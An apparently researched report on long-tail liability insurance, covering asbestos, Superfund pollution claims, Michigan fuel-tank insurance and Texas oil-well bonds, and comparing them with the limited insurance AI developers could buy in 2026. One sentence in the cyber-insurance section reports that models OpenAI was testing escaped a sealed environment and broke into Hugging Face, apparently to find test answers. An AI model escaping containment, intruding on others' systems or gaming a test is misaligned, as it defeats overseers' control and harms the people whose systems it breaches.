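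The court also held that any insurer whose policy applied owed Keene the whole claim, up to the policy limit, and could then seek contributions from the other insurers. Judge Patricia Wald disagreed on this point and thought Keene should pay a share for years when it had no insurance. Her position seems fairer to insurers, which had received no premium for those years. The majority replied that each policy promised to pay "all sums" Keene owed for a covered injury and didn't reduce that amount for uninsured years.

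Suppose a worker breathed one company's asbestos from the start of 1955 to the end of 1975 and was diagnosed in 1985. A court orders the company to pay $651,000, which is $31,000 for each of the 21 years of exposure, or $21,000 for each of the 31 years from 1955 through 1985. The company has a separate occurrence policy for each calendar year, with a limit high enough to cover the whole claim.

| Rule | Company had cover from 1955 through 1985 | Company had asbestos cover only through 1975 | Company had cover only from 1976 |
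|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure, divided by time | Policies of 1955–1975 pay $31,000 each | Policies of 1955–1975 pay $31,000 each | Company pays everything |
| Manifestation | Policy of 1985 pays $651,000 | Company pays everything | Policy of 1985 pays $651,000 |
| Continuous trigger, full payment from one insurer | Company chooses any policy from 1955–1985 | Company chooses any policy from 1955–1975 | Company chooses any policy from 1976–1985 |
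| Continuous trigger, divided by time | All 31 policies pay $21,000 each | Insurers pay $441,000 and the company $210,000 | Insurers pay $210,000 and the company $441,000 |

The rule a company or insurer preferred often depended on when its policies were in force. Eagle-Picher had no cover for asbestos claims before 1968, so it argued at trial for the manifestation rule. After the Keene decision, it asked the appeals court for the continuous trigger. Underwriters at Lloyd's of London argued on both sides of the same case.

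Keene could use only one policy's limit for each injured person, but it could choose a different policy for the next, so over thousands of lawsuits it could draw on the limits of many years' policies. Coverage Opinions' *Happy 40th B-day To Keene* credits the case with bringing long-expired policies back into use. Companies began searching their archives for them, and a risk consultant told Insurance Journal in 2001 that a company's "life raft" was probably in its own files.

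A favorable rule helped a policyholder less if its insurer had failed. Azrock made asbestos floor tiles from the 1930s to the early 1980s and was first sued over them in 1989. In a later case about its insurance, the Fifth Circuit noted that Azrock had no liability cover before 1958 and that its main insurer for the next 25 years had become insolvent in 1994.

Courts still disagree about how to divide the cost. In *Stonewall Insurance Co. v. Asbestos Claims Management Corp.* (1995), the Second Circuit approved dividing it by time and made the manufacturer pay for years when it had chosen not to buy enough insurance, but not for later years when insurers no longer sold asbestos cover. Missouri has favored making one insurer pay in full, according to the law-firm blog Policyholder Pulse. The same injury under the same policy wording can therefore cost an insurer very different amounts in different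 states.

### How the losses reached Lloyd's

Most large insurers survived asbestos, helped by the same delay that had made the claims hard to predict. They earned investment income for decades before they paid. Inflation also reduced the real value of the limits on their old policies. US consumer prices roughly quadrupled between 1955 and 1985, so a $1 million limit from 1955 was worth about $250,000 in 1955 dollars by the time of the diagnosis in the example.

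Lloyd's came much closer to ruin. Its capital came from wealthy individuals, known as Names, who pledged their personal assets. Large US manufacturers often bought excess cover there, which pays once another insurer's limit runs out. The Insurance Coverage Law Bulletin (2002) notes that Lloyd's wrote many policies during the years of widespread asbestos use. Lloyd's underwriters also reinsured American insurers, so a US insurer that paid a large asbestos claim from the 1960s could recover part of the money from Lloyd's.

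Asbestos claims often fell on Names who had not collected the original premiums. A Lloyd's syndicate, the group of Names behind a policy, existed for a single year of business. It normally closed its accounts after three years by paying a premium to a later syndicate, which took over any remaining claims. Lloyd's called this "reinsurance to close". Because the process was repeated year after year, someone who joined in 1980 could become liable for a policy sold in 1955. The system worked as long as each closing premium was large enough. For asbestos the premiums were far too small, and nobody found out until the liabilities had passed through many syndicates.

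The Names at Lloyd's lost about £8 billion on the business of 1988 to 1992. Storms, an oil platform explosion and reinsurance that circulated the same risks within the market caused much of this, so asbestos was not the only reason Lloyd's nearly failed. But asbestos claims had no clear upper limit, which made it hard for Lloyd's to attract new capital. Some Names sued, claiming that Lloyd's had recruited them while concealing the asbestos problem. The English courts rejected the allegation of fraud.

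In 1996 a new company, Equitas, reinsured nearly all of Lloyd's liabilities from 1992 and earlier, apart from life insurance. Equitas sold no new policies and only paid old claims, an arrangement insurers call run-off. Underwriters at Lloyd's could then sell new policies to customers who didn't have to worry that old asbestos claims would use up the money needed to pay theirs. The Names who had backed the old policies were still legally liable if Equitas ran out of money.

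### Selling old liabilities

That risk led to a second deal ten years later. In 2006 National Indemnity, an insurer owned by Warren Buffett's Berkshire Hathaway, agreed to reinsure Equitas. National Indemnity received about $7.1 billion in cash and securities and promised to pay claims and expenses up to nearly $14 billion. The limit was about $5.7 billion above what Equitas then expected to owe. A Berkshire subsidiary also took over handling claims.

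Berkshire could accept about $7 billion to pay up to $14 billion in claims because the claims would arrive over decades, and it could invest the money in the meantime. At a 5 percent annual return, $7.1 billion grows to nearly $14 billion in about 14 years. Berkshire would then profit even if it had to pay the full limit, as long as it paid later than that on average. If claims came sooner, or investments did badly, it could lose money.

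National Indemnity therefore took on uncertainty about both the total cost of the claims and their timing. The Names got much better protection against the failure of Equitas, and in 2009 an English court approved a transfer that ended their liability under English law. People with asbestos disease now had a stronger company backing the old policies, although such a buyer profits from paying claims slowly.

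Other sellers have used the same market. The Hartford, a large US insurer, bought $1.5 billion of protection from National Indemnity for its asbestos and pollution liabilities, according to Carrier Management. Enstar, a Bermuda insurance group, bought a whole company, Dana Companies, for $91.5 million. A buyer will pay for a company with asbestos liabilities if the company's cash and rights under old insurance policies seem to be worth more than the claims against it.

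An insurer can also buy back its own policy. In 2003, the manufacturer Honeywell agreed to give up all its claims under its old Lloyd's policies in exchange for $472 million in cash from Equitas. Honeywell got a certain and immediate payment, but it could no longer collect under those policies if the claims against it later cost more.

These sales depend on someone being able to estimate the liabilities. By 2006 National Indemnity could study more than thirty years of asbestos claims, and it still insisted on a limit. No such record exists for AI harms that surface late. A market in old liabilities might help an AI insurer leave the business in 2050, but it can't give anyone a reliable price in 2026.

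### How far AI resembles asbestos

The most worrying similarity between asbestos and AI is that a policy's premium may bear no relation to what the insurer eventually pays out. In the 1950s and 1960s, insurers sold manufacturers general cover priced for ordinary accidents, and courts later applied it to asbestos diseases. An insurer that sells an occurrence policy today without mentioning AI could likewise end up covering AI harms it never priced.

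The law could also change again. Abraham argues in *The Long-Tail Liability Revolution* that judges, not legislators, made almost all the changes that created long-tail liability, and that new technologies could lead to more. An insurer that watched only Congress in 1970 would have missed Borel and Keene. Judges apply new interpretations to policies already sold, so insurers can't solve the problem by charging more for future ones.

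Businesses that rely on the same few models could all face claims at once, as thousands did with asbestos. If a model's developer went bankrupt, claimants would probably look for other defendants, as they did after the asbestos bankruptcies. A hospital's insurer could then have to pay for a fault in a model the hospital didn't build.

The evidence would be much weaker, though, because a psychological injury has no equivalent of mesothelioma, which only asbestos is known to cause, or of scarring that shows on an X-ray. But weak claims can still be expensive in large numbers. Most of the later asbestos claimants were not seriously ill, and companies often settled in bulk without examining each case closely.

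Asbestos was also much the same material in 1936 and 1969. Borel couldn't say whose dust had harmed him, but every manufacturer had exposed him to the same mineral. AI models differ from one another and change often, so a court may find it harder to hold several developers jointly liable. The exception would be a harm common to chatbots, such as emotional dependence, if it turned out to be real.

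Insulation workers could often reconstruct where they had worked from employment records, union membership and the memories of colleagues. Most people use a chatbot alone, so they would have no similar way to reconstruct deleted conversations.

Developers sued in the United States may also have a defence similar to the EU's state-of-the-art rule. In 1991 the California Supreme Court ruled that manufacturers can defeat a claim over a missing warning by showing that scientists didn't know about the risk when the product was made (Los Angeles Times, *Makers of Hazardous Products Get Legal Shield*, 1991). Asbestos companies had trouble with this argument because the medical literature on the risk went back to 1924.

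Asbestos is better evidence of what old policies can cost insurers than of how many late AI claims will succeed. Insurers now exclude asbestos, as the Kirkland policy does. If they exclude AI harms early enough, people injured by AI in the 2040s may have no old policies to claim on. Some asbestos victims already face a similar problem because nobody can trace their employer's insurer, and Britain has created a scheme to compensate those with mesothelioma.

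## Pollution claims and what happened when polluters had to carry cover

Most asbestos liability came from court rulings, but Congress created much of the liability for old pollution in a single law. Insurers responded by excluding pollution from their ordinary policies. Regulators later required some polluters to carry cover. Economists' studies of how those companies responded are some of the best evidence on whether requiring cover for slow harms makes a company more careful.

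### A law that reached back to 1971

In July 1971 two men dumped about 85 drums of chemical waste into a trench on a farm near Verona, Missouri. The waste contained dioxin, which is highly toxic, and came from a nearby plant where Northeastern Pharmaceutical & Chemical Company made an antiseptic. The company stopped production the following year. In 1974 it sold its assets, paid its debts and gave what was left to its shareholders. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) learned about the drums in 1979 from an anonymous tip.

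In December 1980 Congress passed the Superfund law, nicknamed after a trust fund for cleanups. Anyone who generated or transported the hazardous material at a site, or who owned or operated the site, is liable under the law, according to RAND's *Releasing Small Firms from Superfund Liability*. The EPA doesn't have to prove that a polluter was negligent (Alberini and Austin 1999, *Accidents Waiting to Happen*).

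The drums had been in the ground for nine years when the law passed. The defendants argued that the law didn't apply to conduct that old, but in 1986 the Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that it did. The company was liable whether or not it had been negligent, and the vice president who had approved the disposal was personally liable too.

Courts also usually hold each polluter liable for the whole cleanup if nobody can separate its share of the harm. If twenty companies each sent the same amount of waste to a dump, nineteen no longer exist, and the cleanup costs $40 million, the remaining company owes all $40 million instead of $2 million. It can sue the others for their shares, but they have nothing to pay with. The Supreme Court made the cost easier to divide in 2009, when it accepted a rough calculation based on land area, years of use and the chemicals involved.

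A law passed in 1980 can't make anyone handle waste more carefully in 1971. At most, companies learn from it that a future legislature might also impose liability retroactively. Insurers couldn't account for the law in the premiums they collected in 1971 either, because Congress hadn't written it yet.

### From "sudden and accidental" to no pollution at all

Insurers began adding a pollution exclusion to their general liability policies in 1970, before Superfund, and made it part of the standard form in 1973. The exclusion did not apply if the release was "sudden and accidental". Insurers would clearly pay if a tank burst, but whether they had to pay for one that had been leaking for ten years depended on what "sudden" meant.

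State courts disagreed for years about what "sudden" meant. Georgia's supreme court decided in 1989 that it could mean "unexpected". Courts generally read unclear wording in the policyholder's favour, so slow seepage could be covered. Michigan's supreme court held in 1991 that "sudden" also meant quick, and refused cover to the drug company Upjohn for a tank that had leaked over several weeks. New Jersey's supreme court agreed with Michigan about the word in 1993 but still wouldn't let insurers rely on it, because the industry had told state regulators in 1970 that the new clause merely clarified existing cover. A company whose landfill had leaked slowly for a decade might have cover in Georgia or New Jersey but none in Michigan.

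Insurers also argued that their policies covered only "damages", and that a government cleanup bill did not count as damages. The Eighth Circuit accepted this in 1988, in a dispute over Northeastern Pharmaceutical's insurance. Missouri's supreme court rejected that reading of Missouri law in 1997, a quarter of a century after the dumping.

In 1985 insurers introduced a much broader exclusion, which lawyers call the absolute pollution exclusion, and they added it to the standard form the next year. It dropped the exception for sudden releases and also excluded the cost of government-ordered cleanups. It kept a few narrow exceptions, such as smoke from an accidental fire.

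Even this wording led to lawsuits. In 1997 the Illinois Supreme Court made an insurer defend a landlord whose faulty furnace had given off carbon monoxide, because the judges thought the exclusion applied only to environmental pollution in the ordinary sense. Courts in some other states apply the exclusion to almost any harmful substance.

The absolute exclusion protected insurers only on policies they had yet to sell. Their occurrence policies from the 1960s and 1970s still applied to damage in those years, so companies searched for old policies to pay for pollution claims, as they did for asbestos. Someone whose land became contaminated in 1990 was therefore worse off than someone whose land became contaminated in 1970, at least if the polluter had no other money.

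### What the disputes cost

Insurers' early spending on Superfund went mostly to transaction costs, meaning the cost of settling who should pay, rather than to cleanup. *Superfund and Transaction Costs* (Acton, Dixon and colleagues, 1992), a RAND study, separated the two kinds of spending at waste sites for insurers and very large industrial firms. *Fixing Superfund* (Dixon, 1994), which drew on RAND's earlier work, put transaction costs at 88 percent of what insurers spent between 1986 and 1989.

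Polluters spent a smaller share on transaction costs, 32 percent through 1991. Dixon calculated that the private sector as a whole had spent roughly $11.3 billion, of which 36 percent, or about $4 billion, went to these costs. Companies argued with the EPA over how clean a site had to be, with one another over their shares of the bill, and with their insurers over coverage. Insurers that lost could then dispute coverage with their reinsurers.

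The 88 percent figure probably overstates how much insurers would waste in the long run. An insurer pays its lawyers from the day a dispute begins, but it pays for cleanup only after it settles or loses. Acton and colleagues warned that an accurate estimate might not be possible until more sites reached the later stages of cleanup. Dixon expected the private sector's overall share to end up between 23 and 31 percent.

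That is still a lot of money to spend on deciding who should pay. Retroactive liability was bound to cause some of these disputes, because nobody had written the old policies with Superfund in mind.

### Narrower policies for named sites

Companies could buy specialist pollution policies before the absolute exclusion arrived, but that market collapsed in the mid-1980s. *Environmental Risk Management Through Insurance* asked whether the collapse reflected a basic problem of insurability, a fixable flaw, or just a bad phase of the insurance cycle. Work had also stopped on rules that would have made hazardous waste producers prove they could pay for Superfund cleanups.

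Insurers later returned to covering pollution, which suggests that it was insurable on narrower terms. A modern site pollution policy is usually claims-made. It covers listed properties, pays for cleanup as well as lawsuits, and excludes contamination the owner already knows about. The insurer may ask for soil and groundwater tests before quoting a price, and it can set a retroactive date or charge extra to cover old contamination that nobody has found. Most policies last between one and ten years.

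These policies can cover a leak that began decades ago, so they are broader than the absolute exclusion might suggest. But like other claims-made cover, they protect a company against a late claim only if it keeps renewing and no insurer excludes the site in the meantime. Contractors who work on other people's land can often buy occurrence cover, so insurers will accept long-term liability for some kinds of pollution.

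Regulators have softened the cut-off in some cases. The EPA's rules for underground fuel tanks require insurers to accept claims under a claims-made policy for six months after it ends, unless a new policy has the same retroactive date or an earlier one. That is enough time to test the soil when a station changes insurers, but it would make no difference for an illness that takes twenty years to develop.

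### Fuel tanks in Michigan

Most gas stations store their fuel underground. Nearly all tanks installed before 1990 were single-walled bare steel, which slowly corrodes in wet soil. If a leak reaches a town's wells, the cleanup can easily cost more than the station will ever earn. Yin, Pfaff and Kunreuther (2011) argue in *Can Environmental Insurance Succeed Where Other Strategies Fail?* that fines don't help much with owners like these, because small firms can declare bankruptcy. They also found that firms ignore rules requiring them to manage the risk properly.

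In 1988 the EPA required fuel tank owners to show that they could cover at least $1 million per leak. Station owners complained that private insurance was expensive and hard to find, so many states set up funds to pay for leaks instead. An owner typically paid the fund about $100 per tank each year, whether the tank was new fiberglass or rusting steel, and a tax of about one cent per gallon of fuel covered most of the cost.

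The funds in Michigan and Illinois had both run out of money by the mid-1990s. Illinois raised its fuel tax and kept its fund going. Michigan would have needed another $234 million to keep its fund open, and its legislature closed it to new claims instead. From July 1995, tank owners in Michigan had to buy private insurance.

*Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (Yin, Kunreuther and White, 2011) compares Michigan with Illinois and Indiana, which both kept their funds. It uses state records on about 236,000 tanks and every reported leak or spill from 1990 to 2003. Its main measure includes closed stations because closing a leaky station is one way to prevent leaks.

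| State | Who paid for leaks after mid-1995 | Yearly leaks and spills per 100 facilities, 1990–94 | Yearly leaks and spills per 100 facilities, 1996–2003 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | Private insurers | 6.51 | 2.56 | 61% |
| Illinois | State fund | 5.23 | 2.82 | 46% |
| Indiana | State fund | 3.62 | 1.84 | 49% |

Leaks fell everywhere, partly because federal rules gave owners until December 1998 to protect old tanks against corrosion. But Michigan's rate fell further than Illinois's, by 1.53 leaks per 100 facilities. That difference is 23 percent of Michigan's starting rate, or about 3,200 fewer leaks over eight years. At an average cleanup cost of $125,000, the saving is around $400 million.

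Private insurers charged more for riskier tanks. In 2004, one large insurer's base rates ran from $185 a year for a new double-walled tank to $1,850 for a single-walled tank more than 35 years old. A past leak added 10 to 20 percent. In 1997, one insurer refused to cover a typical set of unprotected steel tanks from 1975, while two others wanted $3,800 and $5,610 a year.

Yin and colleagues worked out what this meant for a station with three single-walled tanks that were 25 years old. Replacing the tanks a year early would save the owner about $3,300 in premiums and cost roughly $2,700 because the money would be spent sooner. An owner in Illinois had no such incentive to replace tanks early.

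About half of Michigan's improvement relative to Illinois came from stations that stayed open. They got rid of 16 percent of their tanks, while the number of tanks at comparable stations in Illinois hardly changed. The other half came from stations that closed. The ones Michigan lost had been more likely to leak, though it didn't lose a larger share of its stations than Illinois did.

The study's main weakness is that only one state changed its policy. Michigan started with older tanks and more leaks, so it had more room to improve, and some of its worst tanks might have been taken out of use before the 1998 deadline anyway. The standard errors account only for mistakes in the records, so Michigan could still have improved more for some other reason. However, Michigan's leak rate was above Illinois's every year through 1995 and below it in most years afterwards, which is hard to explain as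 just catching up.

The records also lack installation dates for about one tank in seven in Michigan and more than half of those in Illinois and Indiana, which makes comparisons of open stations less reliable than the overall count of leaks. Nobody recorded how much owners spent on prevention. Owners with private insurance might also have hidden more leaks to keep their premiums down. Yin and colleagues think this is unlikely, because failing to report a suspected leak could cost $11,000 a day and inspectors test the ground when a tank is removed. They called for other researchers to repeat the study in nine states that later closed their own funds.

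### Surety bonds and Texas oil wells

When an oil well stops making money, its owner has to pay to plug (seal) it to keep oil, gas and salty water from leaking into the groundwater. A small company can avoid the bill by pumping until the well is nearly dry and then going bankrupt. This leaves an orphan well, which stays unplugged unless the state plugs it.

Regulators try to prevent this with surety bonds. A surety company promises the state that it will pay up to a fixed sum if the operator doesn't plug its wells, and the operator pays the surety a yearly fee. Unlike an ordinary insurer, the surety can demand its money back from the operator, so it cares a great deal about whether the operator will be able to repay. An operator that sureties don't trust may not get a bond at all.

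Since 1991, Texas had required only some operators to post bonds. A June 2001 law extended the requirement to all operators, starting for each one when its annual license came up for renewal between March 2002 and February 2003. The state assigned the renewal months, so operators couldn't choose when the rule applied to them. In *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (2019), Boomhower used this timing to separate the effect of the bonds from other changes in the oil business.

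The data in Boomhower's *Online Appendix for “Drilling Like There’s No Tomorrow”* cover 10,489 operators. About 15 percent of the established operators left the industry in the year the rule came in, compared with 9 percent the year before. Among the smallest fifth, which typically had less than about $27,000 a year in revenue, the share rose from 16.5 to 28 percent. Among the largest fifth, it stayed at 7 percent.

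Companies leaving the industry abandoned a combined total of about 16 wells a month before the rule, and about three a month after it took full effect. Violations of the state's water protection rules fell by roughly a quarter, and blowouts, which are uncontrolled releases of oil or gas from a well, fell by 69 percent per active drilling rig. The American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019) reports no meaningful change in violations by large drillers.

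The improvement came with little loss of oil production in Texas. Boomhower found that most of the affected production moved to larger firms with better environmental records. Some high-cost production stopped, but its environmental harm may have outweighed its value.

The evidence that small firms left is stronger than the evidence on pollution. For violations, blowouts and orphan wells, Boomhower mostly compared Texas before and after the change, so something else that happened at the same time could explain the results. A comparison with Louisiana gave almost the same result for orphan wells but a smaller fall in blowouts (51 percent). The blowout records often don't identify the operator reliably, so they can't show that small firms caused the improvement.

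The count of orphan wells comes from a 2014 list that leaves out wells the state had already plugged. The state had more time to plug wells that companies abandoned before the rule, so more of those are probably missing. This may make the bonds look less effective than they were.

The size of these effects is surprising, because the bonds are small. According to the Texas Observer's *Dying Oil Companies’ Parting Gift*, a Texas company with 100 wells has to post a $250,000 bond, or $2,500 per well, while plugging and cleaning up a typical abandoned well costs $20,000 to $40,000. On federal land, one bond can cover all of an operator's wells in a state. The minimum is $500,000, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense's *Federal Oil and Gas Bonding* (2026). The federal government spends an average of $71,000 to plug a well and restore the surface (Taxpayers for Common Sense, 2025), so the minimum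 bond would pay for seven wells.

Perhaps the bond mattered more as a test of whether a company could find anyone to vouch for it than as a source of money. That would explain why so many of the smallest operators gave up. It would also mean that bonds are better at keeping weak companies out than at paying for damage when a stronger company fails later.

Plugging is also only part of the cost. Boomhower estimated the damage from one orphan well at about $120,000, of which $109,000 was the risk of contaminated groundwater. The estimate rests on strong assumptions and relies partly on a survey of what Texas households would pay to prevent contamination. But if it is roughly right, a bond that covered plugging in full would leave most of the harm uncovered.

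Companies can also sell a well before they have to pay to plug it. Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman (2026), in *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners*, found that low-earning wells were especially likely to change hands, and to go to companies with lower revenue. Production after the transfer was similar, but the new owners were less likely to plug the wells. The NBER's *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells* puts the number of abandoned and unplugged wells in the United States at 2.1 million. Plugging them all would cost $42 billion at $20,000 each, the bottom of the paper's typical range for plugging costs.

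### The pesticide maker worth $32

In 1973 Allied Chemical stopped making the pesticide Kepone and gave the work to Life Sciences Products, a small company owned and run by two former Allied employees. The company bought the raw materials from Allied and sold the finished Kepone back. Pesticide dust covered the factory floor, and fumes sometimes stopped traffic outside. Alberini and Austin recount that the EPA eventually fined Life Sciences $3.8 million, which the company, then worth $32, never paid.

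Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, studied whether large companies widely avoid liability by moving dangerous work into small firms with few assets. They argue that when work makes people ill many years later, the damages may be enormous, which gives a large company a strong reason to do this, and the delay gives it time. By the time workers develop cancer, the small firm may have closed, and the large one never employed them.

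Ringleb and Wiggins tested this with regressions on the entry of small firms into the US economy between 1967 and 1980. US liability rules became tougher in the early 1970s, around the time of the Borel verdict on asbestos, so companies doing hazardous work faced greater liability by the end of the period. If they were shedding that work, small firms should have multiplied most in the riskiest sectors. Ringleb and Wiggins linked the changes in liability to substantial changes in the rate at which small corporations entered those sectors.

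A new small firm isn't necessarily a way to avoid liability. The regressions count firms that entered, but they don't measure how much work large companies handed off or how many victims went unpaid. The 1970s also brought new federal workplace safety rules and two oil shocks, which could have changed the mix of firms in hazardous industries regardless of liability.

Later evidence supports only part of this account. Alberini and Austin studied chemical spills from 1987 to 1995, when the number of states with strict liability for cleanup rose from 27 to 40. States with worse spills were more likely to adopt strict liability, which at first hid its benefits. After accounting for this, they found that strict liability made spills less severe. They also found signs that riskier work was moving to small firms. But a later version of *Accidents Waiting to Happen* concludes that the number of small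 firms has not necessarily grown. It therefore seems more likely that dangerous work shifted to companies that can't pay for damage than that such companies multiplied.

Of the three main studies, this one covers the longest delays before harm comes to light, but it has the weakest evidence. In the other two, on fuel tanks and oil wells, companies became more careful when they had to pay something before any harm occurred. That is a good argument for requiring cover where harm is slow, because a company can't escape a premium due this year by going bankrupt in 2050. But it doesn't show that an insurer could work out the right premium.

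### Why a fuel tank is easier to price than an AI model

An insurer can learn most of what it needs to know about a fuel tank from the tank's age, material, number of walls and history of leaks. Corrosion works much the same way under every gas station. Michigan, Illinois and Indiana alone had tens of thousands of stations and thousands of leaks, so an insurer that mispriced its policies would soon find out. All tanks had to have some form of leak detection by the end of 1993, and Michigan and Illinois each inspected 30 to 40 percent of their tanks every year.

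Nobody can inspect an AI model for harm that takes twenty years to appear. A tester can check whether a chatbot encourages suicide today, but not whether it will leave a nine-year-old unable to form close relationships at thirty. An insurer could ask about other things, such as how long the developer keeps its records or how it tests new releases. Those may be sensible questions, but insurers have no old claims to show whether the answers predict late harm the way a single steel wall predicts a leak.

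The possible losses also differ. A typical leak cost $125,000 to clean up. A leak in Detroit didn't make one in Grand Rapids more likely, so one insurer could cover thousands of stations and expect a fairly steady number of claims. A defect in one AI model could injure users everywhere, and even a good record for last year's model might be weak evidence about the current one.

Surety bonds depend on someone knowing when the job is done. The state can release a well operator's bond once the well is plugged and an inspector has checked it. An AI model has no such endpoint. A developer can switch off a model it hosts, but people the model has already harmed may not fall ill for years, and the developer can't recall weights it has published.

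A regulator could still ask a developer for a bond to cover a narrower duty, such as guaranteeing that somebody will keep the weights and safety settings of its old models for 25 years even if the company fails. The cost of storing them is far easier to estimate than the harm they might do. The bond would preserve some of the evidence that a claimant in 2052 would need, though it wouldn't compensate anyone.

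Large developers could also do what Allied Chemical did without intending to avoid liability. A developer might only sell access to its frontier model, and a start-up with few assets might use it to build a companion app for children. If the law required only the developer to carry cover, the riskiest products might end up with the companies least able to pay for any harm. If the start-up had to carry cover too, an insurer would at least have to decide whether the app was worth the risk. Some apps would probably never reach the market, much as some of the smallest oil companies left Texas.

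## The cover AI developers can buy in 2026

Anthropic warned investors in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a US company files before it first sells shares to the public, that no single insurer, and "potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", may have enough capacity for a catastrophic AI incident (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Capacity is the money that insurers are willing to put at risk. The company also told investors that its current policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" (reported in Zeballos-Roig, 2026, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*).

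Companies going public tend to list every risk they can think of, because investors can sue over one they left out. The filing is therefore weak evidence that such a disaster is likely. It is better evidence of a shortage of insurance, because brokers describe the same shortage.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI have

Anthropic has already had a loss far bigger than the limit of any specialist AI policy on sale. In September 2025 it agreed to pay authors at least $1.5 billion plus interest for downloading millions of pirated books, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reaches $1.5 Billion Author Copyright Settlement* (2025). Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, reports that the company's insurance didn't pay the whole sum.

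How much insurers paid is unclear. EconoFact notes that Anthropic was reportedly using some of its own funds, but that nobody outside the company knew exactly how much. A think tank report, CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), describes the money as coming from Anthropic's balance sheet and doesn't mention any payment by insurers. The insured share may have been small, since directors and officers policies, a common kind of cover, often exclude intellectual property disputes (Abrams, 2025).

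Anthropic disclosed that it has given indemnities (promises to pay someone else's losses) with no cap, according to Sellers. CSIS reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Google all indemnify business customers against intellectual property claims. For most other losses, OpenAI's standard terms limit what a customer can recover to the fees it paid over the previous twelve months, and other developers have similar terms.

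Suppose a hospital pays $200,000 a year for a model and loses a $5 million lawsuit over a wrong dose. If its contract caps the developer's liability at one year's fees, the hospital could recover at most $200,000 from the developer. The patient, who never signed the contract, could still try to sue the developer directly.

Most public information about OpenAI's insurance comes from one Financial Times report of 8 October 2025, which relied on unnamed people familiar with the policy. By one account, OpenAI had up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, arranged by the insurance broker Aon. Another source told the newspaper that the figure was significantly lower, according to a Reuters summary in Insurance Journal. All the sources agreed that the cover fell far short of the possible claims. Reuters couldn't verify the report.

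Later accounts often repeat the $300 million figure without mentioning that it was disputed, and it is now more than a year old. Even if it was right, it was small for a company of OpenAI's size. Semafor noted at the time that OpenAI had raised $60 billion from investors, 200 times as much.

The Financial Times also reported that OpenAI had considered setting aside investors' money to pay claims itself, perhaps through a captive, an insurer owned by the company it insures. According to CSIS, Anthropic has explored a captive too. Microsoft, Meta and Google have used captives for some of their cyber and platform risks since the 2010s.

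Anthropic could pay many claims without an insurer. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts its money on hand at $131 billion, 87 times the copyright settlement. But Mowshowitz also counts roughly $800 billion in commitments for computing power, and the $131 billion is not reserved for people who might sue in 2050.

A captive would be somewhat safer for late claimants, because its money sits in a separate company that an insurance regulator supervises. It could issue its parent an occurrence policy, which few outside insurers would want to do for AI. But a captive has only what the parent puts in, plus any reinsurance it can buy. If the parent runs short of cash in 2035, it could stop paying premiums and might ask the regulator to let it take some of the money back.

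### Where ordinary policies stop

A nine-year-old who starts confiding in a companion chatbot in 2026 might suffer lasting psychological harm and sue the developer in 2050, at 33. Developers today can buy four common types of policy that might seem relevant to such a claim.

General liability is the only one of the four that insurers normally sell on an occurrence basis, so a 2026 policy could still pay in 2050 if the injury began in 2026. But these policies cover bodily injury, and many US courts don't count psychological harm without physical symptoms as bodily injury. They also cover only accidents, and an insurer could argue that a product designed to hold children's attention did what its maker intended.

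In February 2026 a Delaware judge ruled that more than 20 of Meta's insurers had no duty to defend it against thousands of claims over social media addiction, according to CSIS. The claimants had alleged negligent design, and a chatbot developer could easily face the same allegation. Its insurers might not need an AI exclusion to avoid paying.

Technology errors and omissions cover pays when a product or service fails and costs a customer money. It might cover a claim by the hospital in the earlier example. It usually leaves bodily injury to the general liability policy, so it would be little help with the child's claim. It's also usually claims-made, so a developer would still need to have the cover in 2050.

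Cyber insurance mainly covers hacking and privacy breaches. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing escaped a sealed environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, apparently to look for the answers to the test. CSIS describes a later review, with input from about 700 security chiefs, that urged companies to check how their policies define "user". If the word means only an employee or contractor, the insurer might not pay for what a rogue AI agent does. A slow psychological injury would normally fall outside cyber cover.

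Directors and officers cover protects a company's leaders when shareholders or regulators sue them over how they ran it. Anthropic disclosed that its costs for this cover are rising, according to Sellers. If investors sued in 2050 because executives had hidden an old danger, the policy in force that year might pay for that claim, but it wouldn't compensate an injured user.

The Geneva Association, an insurance industry think tank, compared 14 kinds of AI risk with eight lines of business insurance in October 2025. According to CSIS, cover is available for 13 of the 112 combinations, limited for nine and excluded for 90. That count probably makes the situation look worse than it is, because it includes risks that a line of insurance would not be expected to cover, such as a patent dispute under an employment policy. The bigger problem is that some AI risks have no cover under any of the eight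 lines.

Businesses can still insure against injuries and damage to physical property under general and product liability policies, but insurers have started excluding AI from those policies.

### The end of silent AI cover

Insurers wrote most existing policies without thinking about chatbots. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons 2026) explains that coverage lawyers use the term "silent AI" for cover that exists only because a policy doesn't mention AI. Insurers have not charged for this silent exposure, which *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout et al.) estimates is more than 90 percent of their total exposure to AI agents.

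In January 2026 Verisk, whose Insurance Services Office writes the standard US forms, introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI. Jergler (2026), in *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, gives Verisk's descriptions of them:

| Form | What it removes when generative AI is involved |
|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation |
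| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage under products and completed operations cover |

CG 35 08 matters most for late product claims, because products cover pays when a product injures someone after it has left the company's possession.

The forms apply to harm "arising out of" generative AI, which they define as a system that is trained on data and can create content or responses. Lyons expects disputes over what that wording covers. One of his examples is a factory's badly calibrated vision system, which lets a whole run of defective products through. The system only sorts good parts from bad, but a lawyer could argue that a "pass" result is a response.

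More than 60 insurance groups filed for AI exclusions in 2026, and most used Verisk's forms. CSIS names Chubb, Travelers, AIG, Berkshire Hathaway and W.R. Berkley among the insurers that have filed. The Information reported in April that state regulators had approved more than 80 percent of requests from subsidiaries of large insurers.

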